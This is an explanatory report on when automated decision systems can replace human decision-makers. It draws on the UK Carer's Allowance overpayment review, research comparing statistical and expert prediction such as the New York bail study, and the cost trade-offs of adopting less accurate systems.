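# What automated decision systems need to replace people: capability, autonomy and moral judgement

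## What does it mean for a system to replace a human decision-maker?

An automated decision system is software whose output determines, or largely determines, what an institution does in a particular case. Banks use such systems to accept or refuse loan applications, hospitals use them to read scans, and governments use them to calculate people's benefits and taxes. Some only supply information to an official. Others produce the result that the person concerned receives, and no official reviews the case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, covers software that makes a decision, recommends one, points an official to the relevant law, summarises a file or fetches facts from another database.

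It is often hard to say whether a system has replaced anyone, partly because a decision role combines several duties. A decision role is a post or function whose holder must decide cases, handle exceptions and answer for the results. A loan officer, for example, approves loans, takes calls from customers whose income does not fit the form, and explains to a manager why a loan went bad. Software can take over one of these duties and leave the others to the officer.

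### The steps of a decision

A decision can involve eight steps: gathering facts, sorting them into the categories a rule or model uses, predicting what is true or what will happen, valuing the possible outcomes, choosing, acting on the choice, giving reasons for it, and hearing any appeal. The order varies, and simple decisions skip some steps. A British welfare benefit shows how people and software can divide the steps between them.

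Carer's Allowance pays £86.45 a week to people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone on a disability benefit. Carers may also earn up to £204 a week from paid work, after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earns a penny more loses the whole week's allowance, as Lanyon explains in *End to carer's allowance cliff edge announced in Autumn Budget 2026*. The government plans to replace this rule with a gradual reduction from 2030–31. If the payments continue when a carer has earned too much, an officer at the Department for Work and Pensions has to decide whether the carer owes money back, and how much. The government asked Sayce to find out how tens of thousands of carers had ended up in debt, and her *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) describes the officers' work in detail.

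Software does most of the fact-gathering. Employers report each wage payment to the tax authority. Since 2018, a data service has alerted the department when a carer's pay appears to exceed the limit, if an officer has registered the carer with the service. A program immediately discards some alerts, such as those for carers with no live claim, and queues the rest.

The order of the queue depends on a score that predicts how likely each alert is to change the carer's award. The score uses only the type of alert and how often the employer pays wages, not how far earnings exceed the limit. In 2022–23 officers investigated about 50,000 alerts, and a quarter of them led the department to detect or prevent an overpayment. At the time officers got through only about half of the alerts. When they reached 76% in 2024–25, the share that revealed an overpayment hardly changed. Sayce took this as a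 sign that the score had not been putting the most productive alerts first, because if it had, the extra alerts should have revealed overpayments less often. That inference seems fair, though one year's figures cannot rule out the effect of other changes.

Valuing outcomes means working out how good or bad each would be, such as how much worse it is to miss a £3,000 overpayment than to send a frightening letter to a carer who owes nothing. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) treats recent AI as an improvement in prediction and reserves the word "judgment" for determining these payoffs. Payoff judgement, as this report calls it, is narrower than moral judgement. Officials exercised it once for the Carer's Allowance queue, when they based the business case for the data service on the money it would save or recover. The score ranks alerts accordingly, and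 no officer exercises payoff judgement when the queue is ordered. The department processed half of the alerts because that was enough to meet its savings targets.

People still do most of the coding and choosing. Officers calculate net earnings by hand, and according to the UK government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025), automating that task is several years away. Officers also decide which expenses to deduct and whether to average earnings, which is the hardest decision. A 1996 regulation allows them to average fluctuating earnings over a recognisable cycle of work, over five weeks, or over another period that gives a more accurate figure. Suppose a carer earns £180 a week for three weeks and £260 in the fourth. If the officer assesses each week separately, the fourth week is over the limit and the carer owes £86.45. If the officer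 averages the same payslips over four weeks, the earnings come to £200 a week and the carer owes nothing.

The averaging rule gives officers discretion, meaning that they can choose among lawful outcomes. A judge in a 2003 appeal called averaging "more a matter of judgment than of science". More recently, a tribunal averaged one carer's income over a full year, and the debt disappeared. Australian officials are especially wary of automating discretion. *Automated decision making* (2025), a note on drafting legislation from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, treats the risk as rising with how much human cognition a decision requires. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to get outside legal advice before they automate any discretion.

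The department then stops the allowance or demands money back, often adding a £50 civil penalty. It sends a letter, and has recently begun to telephone carers first. A carer who disagrees can ask the department to reconsider the decision, and staff should then explain aloud how they averaged the earnings. After that, the carer can appeal to a tribunal.

### Three degrees of replacement

In the Carer's Allowance office, software has taken over some tasks, but the officers remain. This is *task replacement*, and the department has described its automation in much the same way. JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) records the department's position that it does not make automated decisions and only automates rules-based processing steps.

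That description leaves out the score, which largely determined which alerts officers opened when they were opening half of them. The system deleted an alert if nobody opened it within 187 days and no new one arrived for the same carer. Each new alert restarted the clock, and Sayce heard of one alert that sat untouched for more than five years. Managers had chosen how many cases to leave alone, but nobody had decided that this carer's case should be one of them. A debt could grow for years while an alert went unopened.

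*De facto replacement* goes further. A person keeps the title and signs the decision, but the software in effect makes it. It is marked by nominal approval, in which the person almost never overrides the system's recommendation. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives several reasons for this. A computer's advice can seem infallible, officials may lack the time or skill to judge the case afresh, and following the advice may protect them from blame. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output even against contrary evidence. Rare overrides don't prove automation bias, though, since a careful reviewer would also seldom overrule a system that was nearly always right.

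In *replacement of the post*, nobody holds the role any longer. This can happen gradually. If a department keeps ten of its hundred officers to handle irregular cases, ninety jobs have gone but the role remains. Even after the last officer leaves, someone is usually still answerable, meaning they must give reasons for a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong. British law has allowed computers to make social security decisions since 1998 but, according to an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, it presumes that a human is responsible for operating them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman similarly recommends that Australian laws authorising automated decisions name an office-holder with ultimate responsibility, such as the head of the department. The duty to answer may therefore pass to someone senior who has never seen the case.

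### Rules, scores, learned models and agents

The software comes in four broad kinds. A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written down, such as a formula in legislation for the rate of a payment. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s built "expert systems" this way. Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that these systems were held back because strict logic is poorly suited to facts that come in degrees, and because extracting knowledge from experts takes a lot of time and money.

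A score combines some facts about a case into a number, and the institution ranks cases by that number or sets a cut-off. The score used to order the Carer's Allowance queue is about as simple as a score can be.

A learned model takes its patterns from past cases, so no expert has to spell them out. In the 1980s, a British medical school with more applications than it could handle tried something similar, using old admission files to develop a program for sorting new applicants. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' choices, including their bias against women and people from immigrant backgrounds.

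An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with tools, rather than only returning an answer as a simpler system would. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents from fixed workflows by the loop in which an agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome and starts again. In a benefits office, an agent might read an alert, write to the employer for a missing payslip, see from the reply that the pay included back pay, redo the calculation and draft a letter to the carer.

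More advanced software does not always replace people more fully. A fixed rule that stops a payment replaces an officer more completely than a software agent whose drafts the officer rewrites. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation* summarises a 2025 Australian investigation into automatic decisions that cancelled people's income support without any consideration of their circumstances. As described, those decisions did not require an advanced system.

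### Capability, autonomy, authority and moral judgement

Capability is how well a system performs a stated task under stated conditions, so it depends heavily on how the task is worded. For example, a program might calculate net pay perfectly but be useless at choosing which period to average it over.

Autonomy is how far a system operates without human involvement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make an agent stop for approval at every step, or let the same agent run with nobody watching.

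Authority is what a system or person has permission to decide, regardless of what they are able to do. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a machine that can give patients medication but is not authorised to do so in a clinic just because it can. In a financial example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a research agent can compose a valid order to a broker but has no permission to place it.

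People can also discover too late that an output lacked authority. In the Australian case of *Pintarich*, a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest on a tax debt. According to Sladen Legal's *Decisions, decisions, decisions*, he used the letter to get a bank loan and paid the agreed lump sum on time. The tax office then told him that it had sent the letter in error and that he owed more interest. Huggins (2018) recounts in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* that he went to court and lost on appeal because the majority held that the tax office had never made a decision. In the majority's view, a decision required a mental process as well as an outward sign of it, and the letter was only the sign.

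Moral judgement is recognising what matters morally in a case, weighing it, and deciding for reasons one can defend, though philosophers disagree about what this requires. In an example from Sayce's evidence, a carer who worked for the National Health Service received a one-off £200 bonus during the Covid pandemic. The department counted the bonus as earnings and asked for a month's allowance back, about £300, which left the carer £100 worse off. A narrow payoff calculation would count only the £300 recovered. A person with moral judgement would notice that the state had thanked someone for work in an emergency and then taken back more than it gave.

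Any of the four can be present without the others, as the Carer's Allowance office shows. Imagine a model on an analyst's laptop that predicts tribunal rulings on averaging better than any officer. It has capability, but it takes no actions and has no permission to decide anything. The queue score has autonomy in a small domain, because it reorders the alerts three times a day without anyone's approval, but it seems to predict poorly and cannot stop a payment. The officers had authority to average earnings throughout the decade to September 2025, but they were working from guidance that misstated the law. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026), the government said it would review more than 200,000 cases and might reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. A charity adviser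 who hears about the £200 bonus may see what is wrong with the demand without being able to do the calculation or cancel any of the debt.

### General intelligence, superintelligence and full autonomy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are terms for levels of AI capability. AGI usually means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that people can do, though writers differ on how capable it must be. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

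A system is fully autonomous if no person approves, supervises or handles exceptions in individual cases. A system can meet this standard with little capability. An ordinary spam filter, which is Zuiderveen Borgesius's example of a fully automatic decision, deletes or diverts messages without anyone checking each one, but it can do almost nothing else. Some definitions also require broad capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), for example, reproduces a five-level scale on which a fully autonomous system can perform all tasks without oversight or control.

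Is any of these three necessary for replacement, or sufficient on its own? Task replacement plainly does not require AGI or superintelligence, since a system took over the ordering of officers' work using two facts about each alert. The answer is less obvious for de facto replacement, and even less obvious for replacement of the whole post, which includes handling exceptions and answering for decisions.

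Whether capability is enough to replace a human decision-maker is more contested than whether it is necessary. One could argue that a superintelligent system would need nothing else, because institutions would eventually give authority to whatever performed best. But performing a task well does not settle who may decide, or who must answer to the people affected, such as a carer, when a decision is wrong. The dispute is over whether a decision role needs this authority and answerability, or whether institutions would stop requiring them once the software was good enough.

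## How capable must a system be to predict as well as the person it replaces?

For many predictions about people, a system needs very little capability to match an expert. Researchers have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s, and formulas simple enough to work out on paper have usually done at least as well. But these comparisons cover only the prediction step of a decision, and people had already chosen and recorded the facts the formulas used.

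In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula, given the same information, would more often be right in predictions such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the expert's method "clinical" because it relies on informal thought and sometimes on discussion with colleagues. A "mechanical" method follows a fixed procedure, such as an equation, and gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same. Meehl concluded that formulas would do at least as well as clinicians. According to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, he limited this conclusion to questions with a few possible answers and still thought clinicians indispensable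 for open-ended ones.

The oldest study in Meehl's book used a very crude formula. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about men seeking parole in Illinois, such as their age, their offence and whether they had held a job. Each man scored a point for every fact in his favour. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess also compared the score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. Their predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the score. Their predictions of a violation were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the score. The psychiatrists could answer that they were uncertain, but the score produced a prediction for every man.

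### Adding up with equal weights

Burgess gave every fact the same weight. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that equal weighting often makes predictions only slightly less accurate. Dawes's best-known example concerns 111 psychology students whom the University of Oregon admitted to graduate study between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated each student from 1 to 5 on how well they had turned out. Dawes then examined how well the information in the students' applications could have predicted those ratings.

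The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the later faculty ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A statistical model used three inputs: the student's score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the student's college. Its weights were fitted to half of the students, and its predictions for the rest correlated .38 with the faculty ratings. When Dawes weighted the three inputs equally instead, the correlation rose to .48.

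The committee's figure is less reliable than the other two because it rests on only 23 of the 111 students. Dawes could not use the rest because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. All three figures also leave out the applicants whom Oregon rejected, so they don't reflect any skill the committee had at spotting hopeless candidates.

An equal-weights score is easy to calculate, but the inputs first need a common scale. Dawes compares an applicant who has a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the test decides almost everything merely because its numbers are bigger. The remedy is to measure how far each number lies above or below the average, in standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the numbers typically spread). Suppose that applicants average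 650 on the GRE with a standard deviation of 75, and that their grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25. If both applicants attended equally selective colleges, their scores are:

- First applicant: (750 − 650) / 75 + (3.3 − 3.5) / 0.25 = 1.33 − 0.80 = 0.53
- Second applicant: (680 − 650) / 75 + (3.7 − 3.5) / 0.25 = 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20

The second applicant ranks higher. The first would rank higher only if the test counted more than about 1.7 times as much as grades.

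Rankings often change little when the weights change, which is why equal weights work so well. Suppose one analyst ranks people by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are uncorrelated inputs, each scaled to a variance of 1. The analysts disagree about which input matters more, but their scores have a covariance of 2 + 2 = 4 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 each, so they correlate at 4/5, or .80. Both analysts will put many of the same people near the top. Dawes and a colleague also tried random weights, fixing only the direction of each input's effect, so that better grades always raised the prediction. The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes in four of their comparisons.

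| What the judges predicted | Human judges, average | Random weights, average | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by students at Illinois | .33 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | .37 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

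Fitted weights sometimes predict better than equal ones. They did clearly better for the 861 patients, probably because the researchers had plenty of cases to estimate them from. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases for each input before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. With fewer cases, the fitted weights pick up chance patterns in the sample.

Some of the experts in this research made predictions for a living. In a study of bankruptcies, 43 loan officers looked at financial ratios for 60 firms and tried to pick out the 30 that would fail within three years. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

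### Why the reviews disagree

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour, so its results depend less on the choice of experts or outcome than those of a single study. On average, mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians. They were substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinicians were substantially more accurate in 6–16%. In the rest, the two performed about equally. The pattern held across different tasks and types of judge, including experienced judges. Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the idea that meeting a person face to face gives human judges an advantage.

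Ægisdóttir and colleagues found much the same result in a second meta-analysis in 2006. Recht reports that statistical methods did better in 52% of the study's 48 comparisons, clinicians did better in 10%, and the rest were close.

In medical diagnosis, by contrast, one review found no clear advantage for statistical rules over doctors. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies in which doctors and a rule assessed the same patients for conditions such as blood clots, fractures and appendicitis. It compares how many patients each method cleared and how many of those patients were in fact ill. The rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of cases in 36 of the 46 comparisons. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, but in those two it also raised more false alarms, so no rule both missed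 fewer cases and cleared more patients than the doctors did.

These reviews probably disagree largely because they measured different things. Average accuracy doesn't show the balance between missed cases and false alarms, and a rule and a doctor may strike that balance differently. One of the larger studies in the 2015 review covered 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a clot in the lung. The rule caught 96% of the clots but cleared only 24% of the patients. The researchers counted a doctor as clearing a patient if the doctor put the chance of a clot below 15%. By that standard, doctors caught 71% of the clots and cleared 67% of the patients. Choosing the better method requires a payoff judgement about how many extra scans are justified to avoid missing one clot.

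The doctors may also have had advantages that Meehl's question rules out. They were judging real patients, and in many of the studies they filled in a structured form, which can improve a diagnosis. Some knew that every patient would have a definitive test anyway, so they could be bolder than usual. In two of three studies of ankle and foot injuries, a well-known rule flagged more patients as possible fractures than the doctors did. Yet in a separate randomised trial, doctors working without the rule sent 99.6% of patients for an X-ray, compared with 79% when the rule was in use. However, researchers often applied the rules afterwards and may already have known who was ill, which would make the rules look more accurate than they were. Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts, so the review is weak evidence that doctors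 are as good as rules, but better evidence that the large advantage rules have shown elsewhere cannot be assumed when doctors are diagnosing real patients.

Later reviews have found models and clinicians roughly comparable. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (2024) covers 41 studies of prognosis, which means predicting what will happen to a patient rather than diagnosing what the patient has now. Given one patient who went on to have the outcome and one who did not, models assigned the higher risk to the first patient a median of 73% of the time, and clinicians 71%. Models were better calibrated, meaning that the risks they predicted were closer to how often the event happened, but only four studies compared this. Sanders (2016), in *Clinical prediction rules for assisting diagnosis*, likewise concluded that existing rules do not clearly outperform clinicians,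 but that they may improve care in some conditions.

A system only has to predict as well as a person to replace them at prediction. Even the sceptical reviews are fairly favourable to formulas by that standard, since the most common result in medicine is that formulas and people predict about equally well.

### What formulas borrow from people

Dawes thought that experts were "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". Coding information means turning an observation into a category or number that a formula can use, such as "previous arrests: 3". A study of Hodgkin's disease by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn shows the difference between the two skills. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died, coded the features they saw in the tissue, and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. These ratings had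 almost no relationship with how long the patients survived. A formula that combined the doctors' codings did predict survival, so the doctors had seen the relevant signs but lost the information when they combined them into a rating.

One reason is that people are inconsistent. The same expert may treat similar cases differently because of tiredness, mood or the case that came before. Researchers have tested this by using a judge's past judgements to estimate how much weight the judge gives to each fact, then building a formula with those weights. The formula usually predicts better than the judge, even though it is built without any data on outcomes. In one study, this was true of 26 out of 29 clinical psychologists. The formula applies the judge's policy in the same way every time, although Dawes's results with random weights suggest that the policy itself contributes only modestly to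 the formula's accuracy.

Recht adds a mathematical reason. Suppose that 100 defendants have identical records and 70 of them will turn up for trial. If nothing else is known about them, predicting that all 100 will turn up gives 70 correct answers. An expert who picks 70 at random as likely to appear, to match the true mix, will on average be right only 58 times (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). Varying the predictions within the group lowers the average unless the variation is based on information outside the record. So when predictions must use fixed data and are judged by average success, a rule based on past rates is nearly unbeatable, provided the future resembles the past. Recht calls this a rigged game. That seems a little harsh, since Meehl's opponents had claimed that clinicians would win it, but the mathematics explains why the results are so uniform.

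A system that takes over the whole prediction step must also do the coding, which is much harder than adding up. Software already does this for some kinds of image. Health Imaging, a trade publication, reported on a meta-analysis in which AI diagnosed hip fractures about as well as expert radiologists and surgeons. The same research found, however, that machine learning offered no substantial benefit over traditional statistics in predicting how patients would fare after surgery.

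Language models can read a doctor's notes or a parole file and return the categories that a formula needs. Meehl noted in 1986 that computers could still barely recognise printed characters. Recht observes that language models can now process entire electronic health records, so far more of what a clinician writes down has become usable. But a model that can read a record may still code it incorrectly. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models redo 37 text-coding tasks from published social science, then used the results to test more than 2,000 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about one in three conclusions differed from those that human coding supported. More accurate models caused fewer such errors, and models have improved considerably since then, so the rate today is probably lower. But the study tested research conclusions, not decisions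 about individual cases, so an institution would have to check how accurately a model codes the cases in its own files. An officer who decides whether a line on a carer's payslip is regular pay or a one-off bonus is also coding, and a mistake there changes what the carer owes.

### The bail study

Most of this research used small samples and gave the experts little reason to try hard. The best-known attempt to repeat it with a real decision concerns bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains why a predictive model suits this kind of decision. Someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only how likely rain is. Bail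 is like the umbrella decision because the judge already knows that jail would stop the defendant from fleeing, and has to predict whether the defendant would flee if released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a model to predict that outcome from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The model was a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers tested it on about 111,000 cases not used in training.

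Among the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, it predicted that about 63% would fail to appear in court. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56% of those released did miss court. The judges might have had good reason to release them. Perhaps they recognised the danger but disliked sending people to jail.

The researchers could test that explanation because chance largely determined which judge heard a case, and some judges were stricter than others. The extra people whom strict judges jailed came from all levels of risk. If those judges had ranked defendants by risk, the extra people would have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the next fifth jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed appearances. Using the model to jail the riskiest of the people whom the most lenient judges released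 would have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 2.8%.

That comparison only considers jailing more people. Fully replacing the judges' rankings would also mean releasing people the judges had jailed, and nobody can know whether those people would have come to court. The researchers assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the journal version of the study, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), found that using the model could have cut missed appearances by 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by 41.9% without increasing missed appearances.

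The assumption may be wrong, because judges see things that the records omit. The working paper gives the example of a gang tattoo. If judges jailed every young man with one, they would release only young men without one, and the model would underestimate the danger of releasing the others. To test how much this could matter, the researchers supposed that everyone whom the most lenient judges had jailed would have missed court. Even then, the reduction in missed appearances was about 14%, more than half the original estimate, and the possible cut in jailing was nearly 19%. These smaller figures are safer to cite because they rest on a very pessimistic guess about the missing outcomes.

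The other difficulty is that judges may care about more than missed appearances. A model can look better simply because it is designed for one aim while a judge balances several. Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of the other aims judges were likely to have. Choosing which defendants to jail by their risk of missing court would also have reduced rearrests by 11% and rearrests for violent crimes by 15%. The share of jailed people who were Black or Hispanic would have risen from 88.9% to 90.1%. When the researchers prevented the model from jailing more people from either group than the judges had, it kept almost all of its advantage.

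The researchers could not check whether judges were sparing people who would lose a job or leave children without a parent, because the data did not record work or family. Their indirect evidence comes from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which judges who received statistical guidelines changed their decisions to fit them more closely. The researchers took this to mean that the judges had not already been achieving their own aims, but it could equally mean that judges tend to follow official guidelines. They were more cautious about sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse also count, and thought it would be foolish to claim an improvement there merely because a model predicted reoffending well.

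The New York results also fit the older explanation about inconsistency. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the judges, without any information about who had missed court, and ranking defendants by its output worked better than the judges' own decisions. What the judges noticed in the courtroom seems to have misled them more than it helped. The gain did not depend mainly on advanced software. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that predates modern machine learning, also improved on the judges, though the tree-based model's gain was about 25% larger.

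*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) made the claim about judges' errors more precise by testing whether any reasonable set of preferences could explain a judge's choices. In New York, the test suggested that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk, but it does not show how many of the others predicted well. The estimated gains from following the model, such as the 24.7% cut in missed appearances, come from simulations in which judges cannot override it.

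### The professor's broken leg

Meehl himself raised the most famous objection to formulas. Suppose a formula correctly gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on any Friday, but this week he has broken his leg. Anyone who knows this will lower the prediction to nearly zero. The formula won't, because it has no variable for broken legs, and there may be too few such cases for a statistician to add one.

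Clinicians often argue that their work is full of broken legs, decisive facts that a formula lacks. The data that Grove and colleagues pooled give this some support. In *Clinstix*, a set of university course notes, Vrieze (2016) points out that clinicians clearly did better in only eight of the 136 studies, and that in those eight they had more information than the formula. Vrieze also notes that when clinicians are allowed to overrule a formula, they tend to make its predictions worse. So people do sometimes know a decisive fact that the formula lacks, but they also sometimes think they know one when they don't.

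Meehl proposed recording clinicians' claims that an unusual fact changes the prediction, then checking how often such claims were right. This is sensible for an institution that wants the fewest errors over thousands of cases, but less satisfying for a person whose case is unusual. A carer who appeals against a debt wants the tribunal to look at her payslips, and a low overall error rate does not justify a mistake in her case.

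More capable software could narrow the gap. If the hospital has recorded Glotz's injury, a language model could read the note and adjust the prediction, even if nobody had written a rule for leg injuries. But this helps only when the decisive fact is in the record. A new employer, a reconciliation with a parent or a car that won't start on the morning of a hearing may never be recorded.

### When more data and better models add little

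*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg, Kindel and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a large experiment that tested how well data and technique can predict life outcomes. The organisers used a study that had followed several thousand American children from birth, many of them with unmarried parents. Competing teams received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the household had been evicted. The teams then had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results the organisers had withheld.

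The organisers received valid predictions from 160 teams, many of which used advanced machine learning. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best score was about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple benchmark model that used four facts about each family did almost as well. A score of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45, which is about what Dawes got by adding three numbers from an application form.

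The result leaves open whether these lives were predictable in principle. A few thousand families is a small sample from which to learn how 13,000 variables interact, so more data might help. For *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They found that some errors arose because important events happened after the period the data covered, and others because the survey had never asked about something that mattered, such as help from a particular relative. A more powerful model can learn more from the same data, but it cannot make up for either gap.

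COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used for more than a million defendants, draws on over 130 variables. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no better than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. To predict missed court dates, the article recommends a much simpler kind of score that selects a few useful facts and rounds their weights.

If predictions cannot be very accurate, an institution has to ask whether they should determine its decisions at all. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2024) raises this question about systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction, which it calls "predictive optimization". The paper examines eight such systems, in fields including criminal justice, lending, hiring and child welfare, and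 identifies seven recurring problems. Some are technical. For example, accuracy may fall when the population changes, or the model may predict arrests when the institution cares about crimes. Others would remain even if the predictions were good, such as the difficulty of contesting a forecast about something one has not yet done.

They criticise bail scores because the bail study took for granted that the only options were jail or release. As Recht quotes them, treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem doesn't help anyone discover better interventions. A defendant who is likely to miss court because she has no childcare might come if the court offered some. A model that ranks people for jail will correctly rate her as high risk, but its score won't show that there was a cheaper solution. Kleinberg and colleagues could reply that a judge who has only two options still has to choose between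 them, and that the judges in their data chose badly.

Several of the seven problems also affect human decision-makers, who can misjudge people from unfamiliar groups or give reasons that nobody can check. Wang and colleagues' case is therefore stronger against assuming that accurate prediction makes a decision legitimate than against using formulas where a prediction is needed anyway. On that view, a model in the bail court would estimate the risk, and a person would decide whether jail is an acceptable response to it.

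## When does an organisation gain by replacing a person with a less accurate system?

An organisation gains from replacing a person with a less accurate system when it saves more money per case than the extra mistakes cost it on average. This can happen when mistakes are cheap enough or when somebody else pays for them.

Suppose a person costs $40 a case and gets 5% of cases wrong, while a system costs $1 a case and gets 15% wrong. If each mistake costs the organisation $200, mistakes add an average of $10 a case for the person and $30 for the system, bringing the totals to $50 and $31. The organisation saves $19 a case by using the system, even though the system makes three times as many mistakes.

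The saving shrinks as mistakes become more expensive. The system is $39 cheaper to run but makes ten more mistakes in every hundred cases, so the two options cost the same when a tenth of the loss equals $39:

break-even loss = (person's cost − system's cost) / (system's error rate − person's error rate) = $39 / 0.10 = $390

If a mistake costs more than $390, the organisation should keep the person. Making the system cheaper would hardly change that threshold, since even a free system would break even at $400. Making it more accurate would matter far more. If the system got 10% of cases wrong, the break-even loss would double to $780, and at 6% it would rise to $3,900.

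The $1 leaves out the cost of building the system. If that was $1.9 million, an organisation saving $19 a case would need 100,000 cases to recover it. A national benefits office might process that many in months, but a small charity never would, even with the same software and error rates.

The stakes also vary from case to case. An organisation that knew the stakes in advance would send cases with more than $390 at risk to a person and leave the rest to the system. This is difficult because a debt of £300 may be a nuisance to one carer and a month's food to another, and the file may not show the difference.

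### Who pays for the mistakes

The break-even loss counts only the organisation's own loss, which can be much smaller than the total harm. When an agency wrongly refuses a benefit, the applicant goes without the money and spends weeks appealing, while the agency may lose only the cost of handling the appeal. If the organisation bears a quarter of the harm, the total harm must reach $1,560 before the organisation loses $390.

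If a mistake does $1,000 of harm in total, the organisation's own costs are $52.50 a case with the person and $38.50 with the system, so it switches. But the total cost, including everyone else's losses, rises from $90 to $151 a case. The organisation is $14 better off and everyone else is $75 worse off. Compensation, fines and easy appeals can move some of the harm back onto the organisation. If it had to pay for all of it, the threshold for switching would return to $390 of harm per mistake.

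Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, put the organisation's side of this comparison into a general rule. Moving a task from a person to an AI system lowers the organisation's costs if and only if

C′ + λR′ < C + λR

Here C is the direct cost of the person, R is the risk the person brings, and C′ and R′ are the same for the AI system. The number λ converts risk into money and is larger for organisations that are more sensitive to risk. In the example above, λR is $10 and λR′ is $30. The paper divides the AI system's risk into unreliability, breaches of law or regulation, and damage to reputation, which each organisation can weight differently. For example, a hospital might put most weight on regulation and a shop on reputation.

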